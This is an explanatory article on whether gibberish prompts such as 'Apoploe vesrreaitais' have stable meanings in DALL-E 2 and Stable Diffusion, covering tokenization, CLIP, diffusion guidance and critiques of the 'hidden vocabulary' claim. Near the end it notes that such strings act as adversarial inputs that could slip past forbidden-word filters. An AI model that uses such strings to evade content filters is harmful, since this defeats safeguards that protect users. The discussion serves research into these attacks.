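# Gibberish words with apparently stable meanings in text-to-image models

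## How an image generator turns any string into a picture

A text-to-image model produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Most prompts are ordinary phrases, such as "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square", which OpenAI used in 2022 to present DALL-E 2. A user can also type letters that form no word in any language. Such a string looks like gibberish to readers, but the model still produces a picture from it, and sometimes repeatedly produces the same kind of picture.

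Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that DALL-E 2 drew birds when they typed "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary. Critics answered that the effect did not hold when the rest of the prompt changed, or that pieces of real words inside the string accounted for it. Other people later built such strings on purpose. The dispute is about why a gibberish string would consistently produce pictures of the same subject. Part of the answer is that the model's ordinary machinery processes gibberish exactly as it processes a sentence.

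### From letters to tokens

A neural network works on numbers, so a program first cuts the prompt into numbered pieces called tokens. These come from a fixed list that the developers draw up before training. A list of whole words could not handle misspellings or unfamiliar surnames. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) solved this problem for translation software by borrowing a procedure called byte-pair encoding from data compression.

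The procedure starts from single characters. It counts all neighbouring pairs in a body of text, turns the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a text of four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", each with a mark (·) at its end. Four rounds give these merges:

- r + · → r·
- l + o → lo
- lo + w → low
- e + r· → er·

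The word "lower" is not one of the four. To split it into tokens, the program breaks it into letters and applies the merges in order, which leaves "low" and "er·". It splits nonsense the same way. The invented string "wolower" becomes "w", "o", "low" and "er·", so it contains both tokens from "lower". None of the merges apply to "dwits", so it stays as single letters, which are also in the list.

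Sennrich and colleagues name two exceptions. One is a character that never appeared in the training text. The other is a fragment like "safeguar", which appeared in their text only inside the longer symbol "safeguard". They found no such case in testing, and undoing a merge would fix it. The system therefore has no way to classify a string of plain Latin letters as an unknown word or reject it.

Real token lists are much longer than this toy one. The list used by the text encoder that matters most below has 49,152 entries, all in lower case, so capital letters make no difference. Frequent words tend to be single tokens, while rare or invented words are split into several. The network receives only the entries' numbers, not their letters. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) say in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind DALL-E 2, that this hides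 a caption's spelling from the model.

### CLIP and the comparison of texts with images

The tokens then go to a text encoder, a network that turns them into the numbers used to guide the picture. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a later model with openly available weights, both depend on an encoder from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To cover as many subjects as they could, they searched for captions containing any of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the titles of its more heavily searched articles, so the captions go well beyond everyday nouns.

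Each network puts out a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. A vector that stands for a token, a text or an image inside a model is an embedding. CLIP's training compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To get the numerator, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a value that depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, it is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3).

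Radford and colleagues trained on batches of 32,768 text-image pairs. Each batch allows about 1.07 billion combinations of a text with an image, of which only 32,768 are genuine. Training adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs and lower that of the rest. As a result, a caption about a bird ends up closer in direction to photographs of birds than to photographs of cars.

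The text encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers update each token's vector with information from other tokens. In CLIP, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Because the end-of-text marker comes last, its vector can contain information from every token in the prompt. CLIP uses that vector, after a final projection, as the embedding of the text.

A gibberish string passes through the same layers and also comes out as a vector. That vector has some cosine similarity to every image's vector, and CLIP has no output that means "no match". The training objective also doesn't determine which vector a string should get if no caption contained it. Daras and Dimakis conjecture that the vector of their bird string lies close to the vector of "bird". They left this as a conjecture because they could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 and look at the results.

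### Removing noise under the text's guidance

The picture itself comes from a diffusion model. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such a model could produce images of high quality. In training, a program takes a real image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where almost none of the image remains. The network receives the mixture xₜ and the step number and learns to predict the noise that the program added. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

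To generate a picture, the program starts with random noise. The network predicts the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a portion of that prediction, then repeats the step. Ho and colleagues used a thousand steps in their experiments, adding a little fresh noise after every step except the last. Other procedures add none, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture. The starting noise is called the seed, and the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds.

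For a text-to-image model, the network receives the text's vectors c as a further input, so its prediction depends on the text. The usual way to strengthen that dependence is classifier-free guidance. As Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set it up, the program blanks out the conditioning information in a random share of the training examples, and a single network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. At each step of generation the program obtains both predictions and combines them:

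ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c) − w · ε(xₜ)

*A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the rule in another common form, which is easier to interpret. With s = 1 + w, it becomes

ε̃ = ε(xₜ) + s · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the network's predictions with and without the text, and s multiplies that difference. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one pixel without the text and 0.5 with it. At w = 2, s is 3, so the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is well above both predictions.

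Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual images but made them less varied. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, adds that the images match the prompt more closely. Developers often set s high. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper Stable Diffusion is based on, used s = 10 to showcase user-written prompts, but only 1.5 for a standard benchmark. At s = 10, guidance multiplies even a slight tilt in the prediction by ten. The formula has no term for whether c came from sensible text, so if a gibberish string's vectors lean only slightly towards birds, guidance can still produce an unmistakable bird.

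### The designs of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 works in two stages, which Ramesh and colleagues write as

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

Here y is the caption, x the picture and z a CLIP image embedding. The right-hand factor is the prior, which takes the caption and produces an image embedding like the one CLIP's image network would give for a matching picture. In the better of the two versions that Ramesh and colleagues tried, the prior is itself a diffusion model, but it removes noise from a vector instead of from pixels. Its inputs include the encoded caption and the CLIP text embedding. It generates two candidates and keeps the one with the larger dot product with the text embedding. The other factor is the decoder, a diffusion model that generates a 64×64-pixel picture to match the chosen image embedding. Two more networks enlarge the picture to 1,024×1,024 pixels without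 using the caption.

DALL-E 2's decoder has its own text encoder, carried over from GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model, so the caption can affect the picture without passing through CLIP. Ramesh and colleagues kept this encoder hoping it would capture features of language that CLIP misses, but found that it helped little. Daras and Dimakis omit both this encoder and the prior when they describe DALL-E 2 as conditioned on the CLIP text embedding of the prompt.

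They also ran one decoder with different inputs. The pictures were clearly worst when it received only the caption, although only 5% of its training had used captions alone. They were reasonable when it received the caption plus the CLIP *text* embedding in place of the usual image embedding. Most of the subject matter therefore seems to come through CLIP, which makes CLIP the first place to look for the source of a gibberish string's apparent meaning, though there may be other sources. OpenAI's production version had a modified architecture and longer training, so the paper is a good guide to the deployed model but not an exact description of it.

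Stable Diffusion has neither a prior nor an image embedding. Rombach and colleagues first trained a network that compresses an image and restores it; in their text-to-image model it shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so that 256 by 256 pixels become a grid of 32 by 32. The diffusion model removes noise inside this smaller grid, which saves a great deal of computing. The text enters through a mechanism called cross-attention:

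Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The text encoder produces one vector for each token, and K and V are two sets of numbers computed from those vectors. Q comes from the half-finished picture. For each place in the grid, the formula scores every token, using d, the length of the vectors, to keep the scores in range. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the formula outputs the weighted average of V. One patch of the picture may therefore draw mainly on one token and the next patch on another.

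For the text encoder in that paper, Rombach and colleagues used the token list of BERT, an older language model, and trained their own transformer together with the image network. For the public release, Stable Diffusion's developers replaced it with CLIP's ready-made text encoder, which they left unchanged during training. They feed the image network the encoder's final-layer vectors for all the tokens, whereas DALL-E 2 uses the single vector that CLIP computes for the whole text. According to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*, the model card of an early release, the training captions were mostly English and prompts in other languages work significantly worse.

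CLIP's text embedding represents a string like "wolower" as a single vector, while Stable Diffusion keeps a separate vector for each token, any of which can influence part of the picture. Information in CLIP's encoder flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vectors for a gibberish string's tokens depend on the words before it but not on the words after it. The embedding of the whole text depends on both.

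### One string, one embedding, many seeds

Once training is over, the same string always gives the same tokens and the same embedding. Ramesh and colleagues call the CLIP text embedding "a deterministic function of the caption". In Stable Diffusion, randomness enters later, through the noise from which the picture starts. DALL-E 2 has two sources of randomness after the text embedding, since the prior can produce different image embeddings for the same caption and the decoder can produce different pictures from the same image embedding.

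Ten pictures generated from one gibberish string share a single text embedding, and guidance pulls each of them towards it, so ten pictures of birds are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the string. Ramesh and colleagues showed that a fixed embedding can preserve content across pictures. When they kept the image embedding of a painting and varied the decoder's noise, the clock in the painting stayed and inessential details changed. GLIDE has no image embedding, but its pictures for the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table" also became more alike in camera angle, colour and size as the guidance increased.

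The model therefore gives some consistency across pictures of the same string, for gibberish as much as for English. But if a text fits several subjects, the prior may produce quite different image embeddings for it, and the pictures will vary. If a string yields birds across many seeds, that indicates its embedding lies in a region where the model draws birds. However, every seed uses that same embedding, and adding one word to the prompt produces a new one.

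## Whether the garbled writing in generated images means anything

Daras and Dimakis copied "Apoploe vesrreaitais" from the garbled writing in a picture that DALL-E 2 had drawn for a different prompt. They reported that some strings have a stable effect, and they also claimed that such strings can be found in the garbled writing, which looks like nonsense to people but in their view often corresponds to things the model can draw. A string could work well as a prompt even if their claim about the garbled writing is false.

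### Reading the writing and typing it back

DALL-E 2 often drew gibberish when a prompt called for lettering. "An image of the word airplane", for example, tended to give a picture with meaningless letters in it. Daras and Dimakis typed such letters back in as a new prompt and frequently got airplanes. They built a method on this that requires only the ability to send prompts:

1. Pick a subject, such as vegetables, and ask for a picture with writing about it. They suggest a book with the word "vegetables" on it, two people talking about vegetables with subtitles, or the word written in ten languages.
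2. Transcribe the letters in the picture.
3. Type some of the transcribed words as a new prompt and see what DALL-E 2 draws.
4. If the pictures have no common subject, try other words from the same picture or generate another one.

The main example in "Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" is an image generated from the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." The image contained the strings "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When used as prompts, the first gave dishes of vegetables and the second gave birds. Running the farmer prompt again produced "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which gave bugs and pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. A second prompt, "Two whales talking about food, with subtitles", produced "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which gave seafood.

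"Vicootes" and the whale string fit the prompts they came from. The bird string doesn't, because the farmer prompt never mentioned birds, though Daras and Dimakis found this string much more robust than the one for bugs. They suggest that the farmers are talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables, but one could just as easily connect farmers with tractors, rain or a market. A link between a string and its source picture is weak evidence unless someone decides in advance what counts as a match, and Daras and Dimakis don't report having done so.

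The transcription is also uncertain. In their paper, Daras and Dimakis give the whale text with the remark "or at least something close to that", while on their project page they give it as "Wa ch zod rea." On the same page, they report typing "Apoploe vesrreaitars", with an "r" near the end, and getting birds. That may only be a typo, but changing a letter can change the tokens, so two readings of the same unclear word can be two different prompts.

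Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that some of the drawn text gave random images, and that they had to experiment with different words and pictures before they found strings that worked. They call robust ones hard to find. They don't say how many strings they tried, so "Vicootes" could be one success out of three or out of three hundred. They also changed their title from "secret language" to "hidden vocabulary", which is a more modest claim because a vocabulary needs only words with meanings, while a language also needs rules for combining them.

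### Hilton's whale test and Daras's reply

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried the whale prompt himself. According to IFLScience's *text to image ai has created its own secret language researcher claims*, he couldn't decipher any text in his first few pictures, so he kept generating until one contained a legible string, "Evve waeles". When he typed that in, DALL-E 2 drew a dessert, footballers, animals and a kettle. Hilton thought the string was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales".

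Hilton chose his string, "Evve waeles", before he knew what it would draw, whereas Daras and Dimakis searched for strings that worked. The string looks a lot like "whales" but produced no consistent subject, which shows that gibberish can resemble a word without reliably producing what the word names. His result doesn't contradict theirs, because they had already said that the method sometimes fails, and one trial is little evidence of how often.

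Daras replied on 3 June 2022 with three more strings, this time with counts. "Tiboer" produced images of sports, "doitcdces" students and "comafuruder" hospitals, each in about 4 of 10 images. The strength of this evidence depends on how often other gibberish produces these subjects and how many strings Daras tried before he chose these three.

### Shane's trials and a string from another source

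Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, ran a wider set of informal trials. She asked DALL-E 2 for several kinds of picture likely to contain writing, then typed some of that writing back in as prompts. Lucky Charms, in the table, is an American breakfast cereal with marshmallow pieces.

| Prompt for the first picture | String typed back | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|---|
| A message in tea leaves | Te at Ecnge | Mountainsides of what looked like tea, cups of tea, a stork |
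| The set of Lucky Charms shapes | lramioicss | Roman ruins, daisies, crackers, noodles, raspberries, a cylinder of marshmallows |
| The set of Lucky Charms shapes | crammmuts | Only food, often in small round pieces |
| The set of Lucky Charms shapes | Hamarkys | Only food, including dumplings |
| A list of common mammals | cnlomeno | The Taj Mahal, European churches, beans, ice cream, tartlets |
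| A list of common mammals | Callmas | Snails, pinecones, a walnut |
| A robot saying something profound | Leotunqualon | Jellyfish, anemones |
| A robot saying something profound | Loclaque | Plates of food |
| None | wltlttf | Pinecones, a white pumpkin, a tomato sandwich, two baby birds, sushi |

The last row is her control. "Wltlttf" came from an early neural network that she had used to invent names for paint colours, so it had no connection to any DALL-E 2 picture. DALL-E 2 still drew sharp pictures of identifiable things from it. So getting clear pictures from a string isn't enough to set DALL-E 2's own writing apart from any other jumble of letters.

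The control also suggests that matches are easy to find. Its pictures included vegetables, birds and seafood, the subjects of the farmer and whale strings. Someone who had copied "wltlttf" from a picture of farmers could have pointed to the pumpkin as a match, or to the sushi if the picture had shown whales. Food also turned up for most of the other strings, so getting food from "crammmuts" isn't very informative. But "wltlttf" gave a mixture, while Daras and Dimakis report that their best string repeatedly gave birds, a consistency the control doesn't explain.

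The list of mammals contains the clearest mismatch. DALL-E 2 had included a snail labelled "cnlomeno", but when Shane typed that in, she got architecture and food. "Callmas", the label on a pigeon, produced three pictures of snails. The tea result didn't hold up well either. When she repeated that trial, the new messages led to energy drinks or plates of food.

Shane described her experiments as "anything but systematic and statistically significant", though she guessed that the writing was not random. She thought it was sometimes a garbled form of the prompt, which the model could still respond to, much as an image classifier can recognise a scrambled photo of a flamingo. In other cases, the writing suited the prompt only because the prompt called for some text. A robot that is saying something needs a speech bubble with letters in it, and if those letters later produce a fitting picture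 when used as a prompt, that may be a coincidence.

### Resembling the prompt and naming a thing

The garbled writing in a generated image can resemble the prompt in spelling or topic without being the model's own name for something. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" were DALL-E 2's word for birds, the model should both draw birds when given the string and tend to write the string when asked for writing about birds.

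There is good evidence that the garbled writing can resemble words related to the picture. Shane noticed that a generated picture of a pier in Halifax could be covered in unrequested, rough versions of "Halifax". A list of mammals she generated contained "Commmals" and "Almals". When she asked for a green apple with a note saying "ipod", the notes read "ipo", "iopo!", "pdo", "ipd", "tod" and, once, "ipod".

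A likely reason is the training data. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a random sample of 100 images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, about 71% contained text, and in around 60% some of that text corresponded to the caption. An image network can learn from such examples that a caption's words often appear in the picture. DALL-E 2 was trained on different data, so these percentages are only a guide. CLIP's image network also responds strongly to writing. In an OpenAI test that Shane reproduces, it classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

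Ramesh and colleagues tried a similar photograph on DALL-E 2's decoder. CLIP rated it 99.98% likely to be an iPod, but when they gave the decoder the photo's image embedding, it mostly drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding evidently kept information about the fruit as well as the label. This shows that writing can appear with an object in a picture without determining what the decoder draws, but the test used a real word on a real photo, so it doesn't settle what happens with gibberish.

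Resemblance alone could also make the read-back method work some of the time, even if the model has no private words. If DALL-E 2 misspells "vegetables" in an image but keeps useful pieces of the word, typing the misspelling back in may produce vegetables, just as a typing error often does no harm in an ordinary prompt.

The evidence for the stronger claim, about names, runs only from text to image. Daras and Dimakis show what DALL-E 2 draws when someone types "Apoploe vesrreaitais", but they report no case in which a request for writing about birds produced that string. They also don't report that "Vicootes" reappeared in their second run of the farmer prompt, which produced a new string for a new subject.

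### Why DALL-E 2 misspelled

Ramesh and colleagues illustrate the spelling problem with pictures for "A sign that says deep learning", where the text on the signs is incoherent. One explanation they offer is that the CLIP embedding may not record precisely how a word in a picture is spelled. The other is that the text encoder receives token numbers instead of letters, so the model can only learn to write a token if that token appears written out in its training images.

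Liu and colleagues at Google tested the second explanation. They first measured how well text encoders represent spelling, without generating any images. The task was to output a word's letters one by one. They compared T5, a language model that reads tokens, with ByT5, a related model that reads text byte by byte and so receives the individual letters. With the encoders frozen, the largest T5 spelled 66% of the most common English words correctly, against 98% for the largest ByT5. T5 did badly on these words because 87% of them were single tokens, so the encoder never received their letters.

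They then trained image generators on top of these encoders, using the same pictures and the same number of training steps. For each of 500 words, every generator drew four images of a sign with that word on it, and software read the results. The generators with ByT5 scored at least 25 percentage points higher than those with T5 on the most common words, and at least 30 points higher on the rarest. ByT5 also differs from T5 in that it was trained on more than 100 languages, but Liu and colleagues argue that this would more likely hurt its English than help it, which leaves access to letters as the best explanation for the higher scores. All of their generators still sometimes dropped, repeated or merged letters, so access to letters doesn't explain every error. They attribute these remaining errors to the image network, which has trouble shaping and placing letters.

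The T5 generators wrote "accomidate" for "accommodate", which sounds the same, and "fighted" for "fought". In tests on 23 irregular verbs, they wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of the pictures, while the ByT5 generators never did. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model without access to letters partly derives a word's spelling from its meaning and from common patterns of word formation. A misspelling can therefore carry information about the prompt's meaning without belonging to any vocabulary. DALL-E 2 was not one of these generators, but it also reads tokens, and the same process would explain why its writing often seemed related to the topic.

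### Bach's argument that the link is spurious

Joscha Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, responded in a Twitter thread on 31 May 2022. He accepted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces birds and said the finding was not a hoax, but he called the connection with the writing in DALL-E 2's pictures spurious.

According to Bach, DALL-E 2 assembles writing from letters and parts of letters, just as it assembles the rest of a scene. This works less well for writing, because an error that would leave a leaf recognizable spoils a word. The resulting text is somewhat similar to what the prompt asked for, but it varies so much that "you get different 'secret words' every time". Bach therefore regards these words as random strings. Random strings can still point to consistent regions of the embedding space, so a string copied from a picture may have a stable effect for reasons unrelated to the picture.

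He describes the model as starting from noise and adjusting the image to maximize its measured similarity to the text. Some earlier systems worked roughly like that, but DALL-E 2's decoder doesn't optimize a similarity score. His main point still holds, because DALL-E 2 also produces a picture for every string.

The claim that the strings are both random and similar to the prompt is harder to defend. If DALL-E 2 tends to write something close to "whales" when someone asks for whales, the string isn't random, and some of the original meaning may survive when a person types it back in. Bach has a stronger point when he says that the strings change each time, since a string that changes with every picture can't be the model's fixed name for a thing. Shane's tea leaves and the two runs of the farmer prompt support this point. Liu and colleagues found words that their T5 generators misspelled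 in all four pictures, including "stomach" and "similarly", but they counted how often the words were misspelled, not how often the same misspelling recurred.

If Bach is right that a string's source doesn't matter, strings copied from pictures of farmers should lead to farm subjects no more often than random strings of the same length. Someone could have tested this by having people judge the images without knowing which kind of string produced them. Shane's "wltlttf" is a first step toward such a test, but it is only one string and she knew where it came from. The resemblance in spelling gives some reason to expect the copied strings to lead to farm subjects slightly more often than Bach's account implies.

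### How well current models write

The read-back method depends on models garbling text, and newer models write much better. A common test, CVTG-2K, has 2,000 prompts that each ask for two to five separate pieces of English text in one picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, puts the leading systems between 0.83 and 0.87 in word accuracy, based on their developers' reports. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports 0.875 for the model it introduces, which means roughly one word in eight is still wrong. Its accuracy falls from 0.892 with two pieces of text to 0.857 with five. On LongText-Bench, which tests longer passages, *LLaDA-Image* lists English scores of 0.956 for both OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2512.

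Such scores may be somewhat too high. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* that text-recognition software is strongly biased toward likely text, so it often reads a malformed word as the correct one. They still find wrong words, missing characters and merged strokes in the output of current models.

Another source of odd strings is writing that nobody requested. In *TangPoetryBench*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four generators illustrate 320 Chinese poems and forbade any text in the pictures. They looked for lines leaked from the poem and for fake, garbled or irrelevant characters. They found these problems in none of GPT-Image 1's pictures, 0.6% of those from Google's Nano Banana Pro, 13.8% of those from ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and 22.8% of those from Midjourney V7. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.43 for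 Nano-banana-2, meaning it drew most of the requested text but also a lot that was wrong or extra. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), garbled text was one of the two most common errors that every tested model introduced unprompted.

Unusual spellings also remain difficult. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tested models on drawing words with deliberate typing errors, and in 30% of the failed attempts they drew a different misspelling. Someone repeating the 2022 experiment could therefore still collect gibberish from current models, though more slowly and mostly from occasional slips. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba compares its own model with competitors and shows a sign on which Seedream 5.0 Lite wrote the opening hours as "12-8M". Better spelling leaves fewer gibberish strings to copy, but it doesn't determine what a model draws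 when given one from elsewhere.

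## Whether a gibberish string keeps its meaning when the prompt changes

An ordinary word like "bird" works with any seed and in almost any sentence. If a gibberish string has the same kind of meaning for DALL-E 2, four things should hold, wherever the string came from:

- Different seeds give the same subject.
- The subject survives a change of style, such as "cartoon" or "painting", and a change of sentence.
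- The string contributes its subject when other words in the prompt contribute theirs.
- The subject appears more often than it does with random strings of similar length.

The comparison with random strings is easy to overlook. If the model drew birds for half of all nonsense strings, a string could pass every other test without any special connection to birds. Choosing the subject in advance also helps, because "birds" is a much stricter criterion than "something with wings".

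### The two best-known strings, alone and together

Used alone, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds consistently across seeds, in 10 of 10 images. Hilton, who disputed most of the claims about a secret language, got the same result. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* quotes him as saying that the string gives birds "every time" and that "there's for sure something to this". "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" is much less consistent and gave bugs in only about half of its images.

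Daras and Dimakis then put the two strings into one sentence, "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Only some of the images showed birds eating bugs. This is roughly the expected result if each string worked as well in the sentence as it did alone, since the second string by itself produces bugs only half the time.

But there may be a simpler explanation: birds eat insects, so a string that produces birds, followed by "eating", might produce a bird with an insect in its beak whatever comes next. To rule this out, someone would have to replace the bug string with other gibberish and count the insects again. Daras and Dimakis don't report such a control, and they don't say how many images they made of the combined prompt.

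Swapping the two strings would test whether they work as subject and object, but DALL-E 2 might fail that test in plain English too. According to Bach, the model can associate two or more concepts but doesn't reliably represent relations between them. The combined prompt can therefore show at most that both subjects appear in the same picture.

An article in The Conversation, a news site written by academics, reported that gibberish words don't necessarily combine into coherent compound images, as words in a language should. It also warned that people had picked the publicly shared images from many outputs, and that few outsiders had access to DALL-E 2 to check them.

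Some strings that look like nonsense can be combined with other words. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), the philosopher Raphaël Millière built strings from pieces of European words and used them in English sentences "with some success". One prompt, "eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling, digital art", was meant to produce a lizard eating a butterfly. He chose the pieces for their meaning, so the strings had a known link to their subjects before he used them in sentences. Millière doubted that even "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was as robust as the English word "bird".

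### What happens when the style changes

Daras and Dimakis report that "An image of a cartoon apoploe vesrreaitais" produces cartoon birds. When they tried the string in several other styles, they sometimes got flying insects instead. They describe what the images have in common as "something that flies". This is a real regularity, but a weaker one than they started with. The insects count against the meaning "bird" but fit "flying animal", a meaning they only arrived at after seeing the pictures.

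Hilton's tests gave less support for the strings having stable meanings. When he added "3D render" to the bug string, he got sea life, which Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* describes as undersea creatures and rocks. When he added "cartoon", he got grandmothers. A test with "painting" produced insects but no birds.

The two sets of tests seem to contradict each other partly because they used different strings. The grandmothers came from the bug string, which was already unreliable, and the cartoon birds came from the bird string. Hilton's insects are close to what Daras and Dimakis saw. Together, the results suggest that the bird string keeps some of its subject in a new style and that the bug string can lose its subject completely.

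A string that gives birds in ten pictures out of ten could stop doing so when one word is added to the prompt, because the extra word changes the text embedding that all ten pictures shared. CLIP was trained on many captions that combine common nouns with words for styles, so its embedding of "a cartoon bird" should be close to its embeddings of pictures of cartoon birds. It had no such training on a string that appeared in no caption, either alone or next to "cartoon".

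As an invented example, suppose the word "bird" scores 0.90 for birds and 0.25 for its next-best subject, while a gibberish string scores 0.30 and 0.25. Used alone, both may produce birds every time, because guidance amplifies even a small lead. Ten pictures made from the string alone would therefore not show how narrow its lead is. If adding a style word to the prompt lowers the score for birds by 0.10, the real word still leads, 0.80 to 0.25, but the gibberish string now scores 0.20 for birds and 0.25 for the other subject.

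### Easy, neutral and hard contexts

Daras responded to the criticism in a thread quoted by HotHardware, writing that the hidden vocabulary "seems robust in easy and sometimes neutral prompts but not in hard ones". For the bird string, "flying" is an easy context, "on a table" is neutral and "in space" is hard. He suggested that the strings may produce low confidence in the generator, so that small changes push it in random directions. He added that "Vicootes" means vegetables in some contexts but not in others.

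An easy context partly determines the picture. "Flying" restricts it to birds, insects, aircraft and a few other things. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais flying" produces birds, one would want to know how often other gibberish strings followed by "flying" do too. The neutral contexts are more informative because a table doesn't suggest birds, and the string still produces birds in only some of them.

A real word can keep its meaning in a difficult prompt. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) includes the prompt "A bass lounging in a tropical resort in space, vaporwave", which combines an absurd action, two settings and a style. DALL-E 2 still drew a bass in 10 of 12 images, and it drew both kinds, the fish and the instrument or speaker. This is only one word, and the prompt came from researchers who were looking for double meanings. Still, it suggests that adding "in space"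 doesn't stop DALL-E 2 from drawing what an ordinary noun names.

Comparing gibberish with rare words would be fairer. Someone could take the name of an obscure bird that appears in few captions, count how often the model still draws the bird when "on a table" or "in space" is added to the prompt, and then do the same with "Apoploe vesrreaitais". This would also define "hard" without relying on whether the gibberish string failed.

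Daras also replied that the strings are an adversarial attack, meaning an input chosen to make a model misbehave, and therefore don't have to work every time. He argued that a system that behaves unpredictably even one time in ten has a security problem worth understanding. He is right about security, because someone who wants to get past a filter on forbidden words can generate ten pictures and keep the one that worked. But a string that produces its subject one time in ten, or only when the rest of the prompt already points to it, hardly functions as a word, so the reply supports the practical importance of the strings better than it supports the idea of a vocabulary.

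### How much chance could explain

According to Vice, Hilton wrote, "My best guess? It's random chance." Whether chance is a good explanation depends on how many strings people tried, how many subjects they would have accepted as a string's meaning, and how much the pictures from a single string resemble each other.

Take "Tiboer", which Daras said produced sports in about 4 of 10 images. The following is illustrative arithmetic, since nobody has measured how often random strings give sports. Suppose that 5% of all images from random strings show sport, and that every image is an independent draw. The probability that exactly k images out of ten show sport is

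P(k) = C(10, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from ten. The probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 images are about 0.599, 0.315, 0.075 and 0.010. They add up to 0.999, which leaves about 0.001 for four or more.

The one-in-a-thousand chance applies only if Daras picked one string and one subject beforehand. If he instead tried 50 strings and would have accepted any of 20 subjects, such as sports, students or hospitals, there were 1,000 pairs that could have matched. If each subject appears in 5% of random images, about one of those pairs should reach four out of ten by luck, and the result for "Tiboer" could be that pair.

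If the images were independent, the same calculation would seem to rule out chance for the bird string. The probability of ten birds out of ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, which is too low to explain by searching through many strings. But images from one string share a text embedding, so they may not be independent.

Suppose that one random string in ten has an embedding from which DALL-E 2 draws sport half the time, and that the other nine never lead to sport. Random strings still give sport in 5% of images overall, but a string of the first kind has a 0.83 probability of giving four or more sports pictures out of ten. For a string picked at random, the probability is therefore 0.083, about eighty times the result of the calculation that assumed independence, so 1,000 pairs would be expected to give 83 hits instead of one.

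Statisticians express this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of images and ρ is the correlation between two images from the same string. In the example, ρ is about 0.47, so ten images are worth about 1.9 independent ones. If one string in twenty always gave birds and the rest never did, ρ would be 1 and ten images would be worth one. A random string would then give ten birds out of ten with probability 0.05, rather than the one in ten trillion expected if the images were independent.

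Finding out how unusual it is for a string to produce birds requires testing more strings. A hundred pictures generated from "Apoploe vesrreaitais" with different seeds would give a precise estimate of how often that string produces birds, but no information about how often other strings do.

### Other strings as the control

A fairly simple test would be to make up 99 strings of about the same length as "Apoploe vesrreaitais", generate ten images from each, and have judges who don't see the prompts count the images that show birds. If none of the 99 matched the original's ten out of ten, the original would rank first out of 100. If it were no different from the other strings, that would happen at most one time in a hundred. Because people noticed the birds only after seeing the pictures, the judges should also record the most common subject for every string. Many strings may be just as consistent,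 with one always giving mushrooms and another always giving churches.

That outcome would fit Bach's account of random strings. The bird results would still stand, but a steady subject would be an ordinary property of gibberish, and explaining it would require no special vocabulary. A later paper, *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), adopts this kind of control by framing its hypothesis about invented words as a comparison with random strings of similar length.

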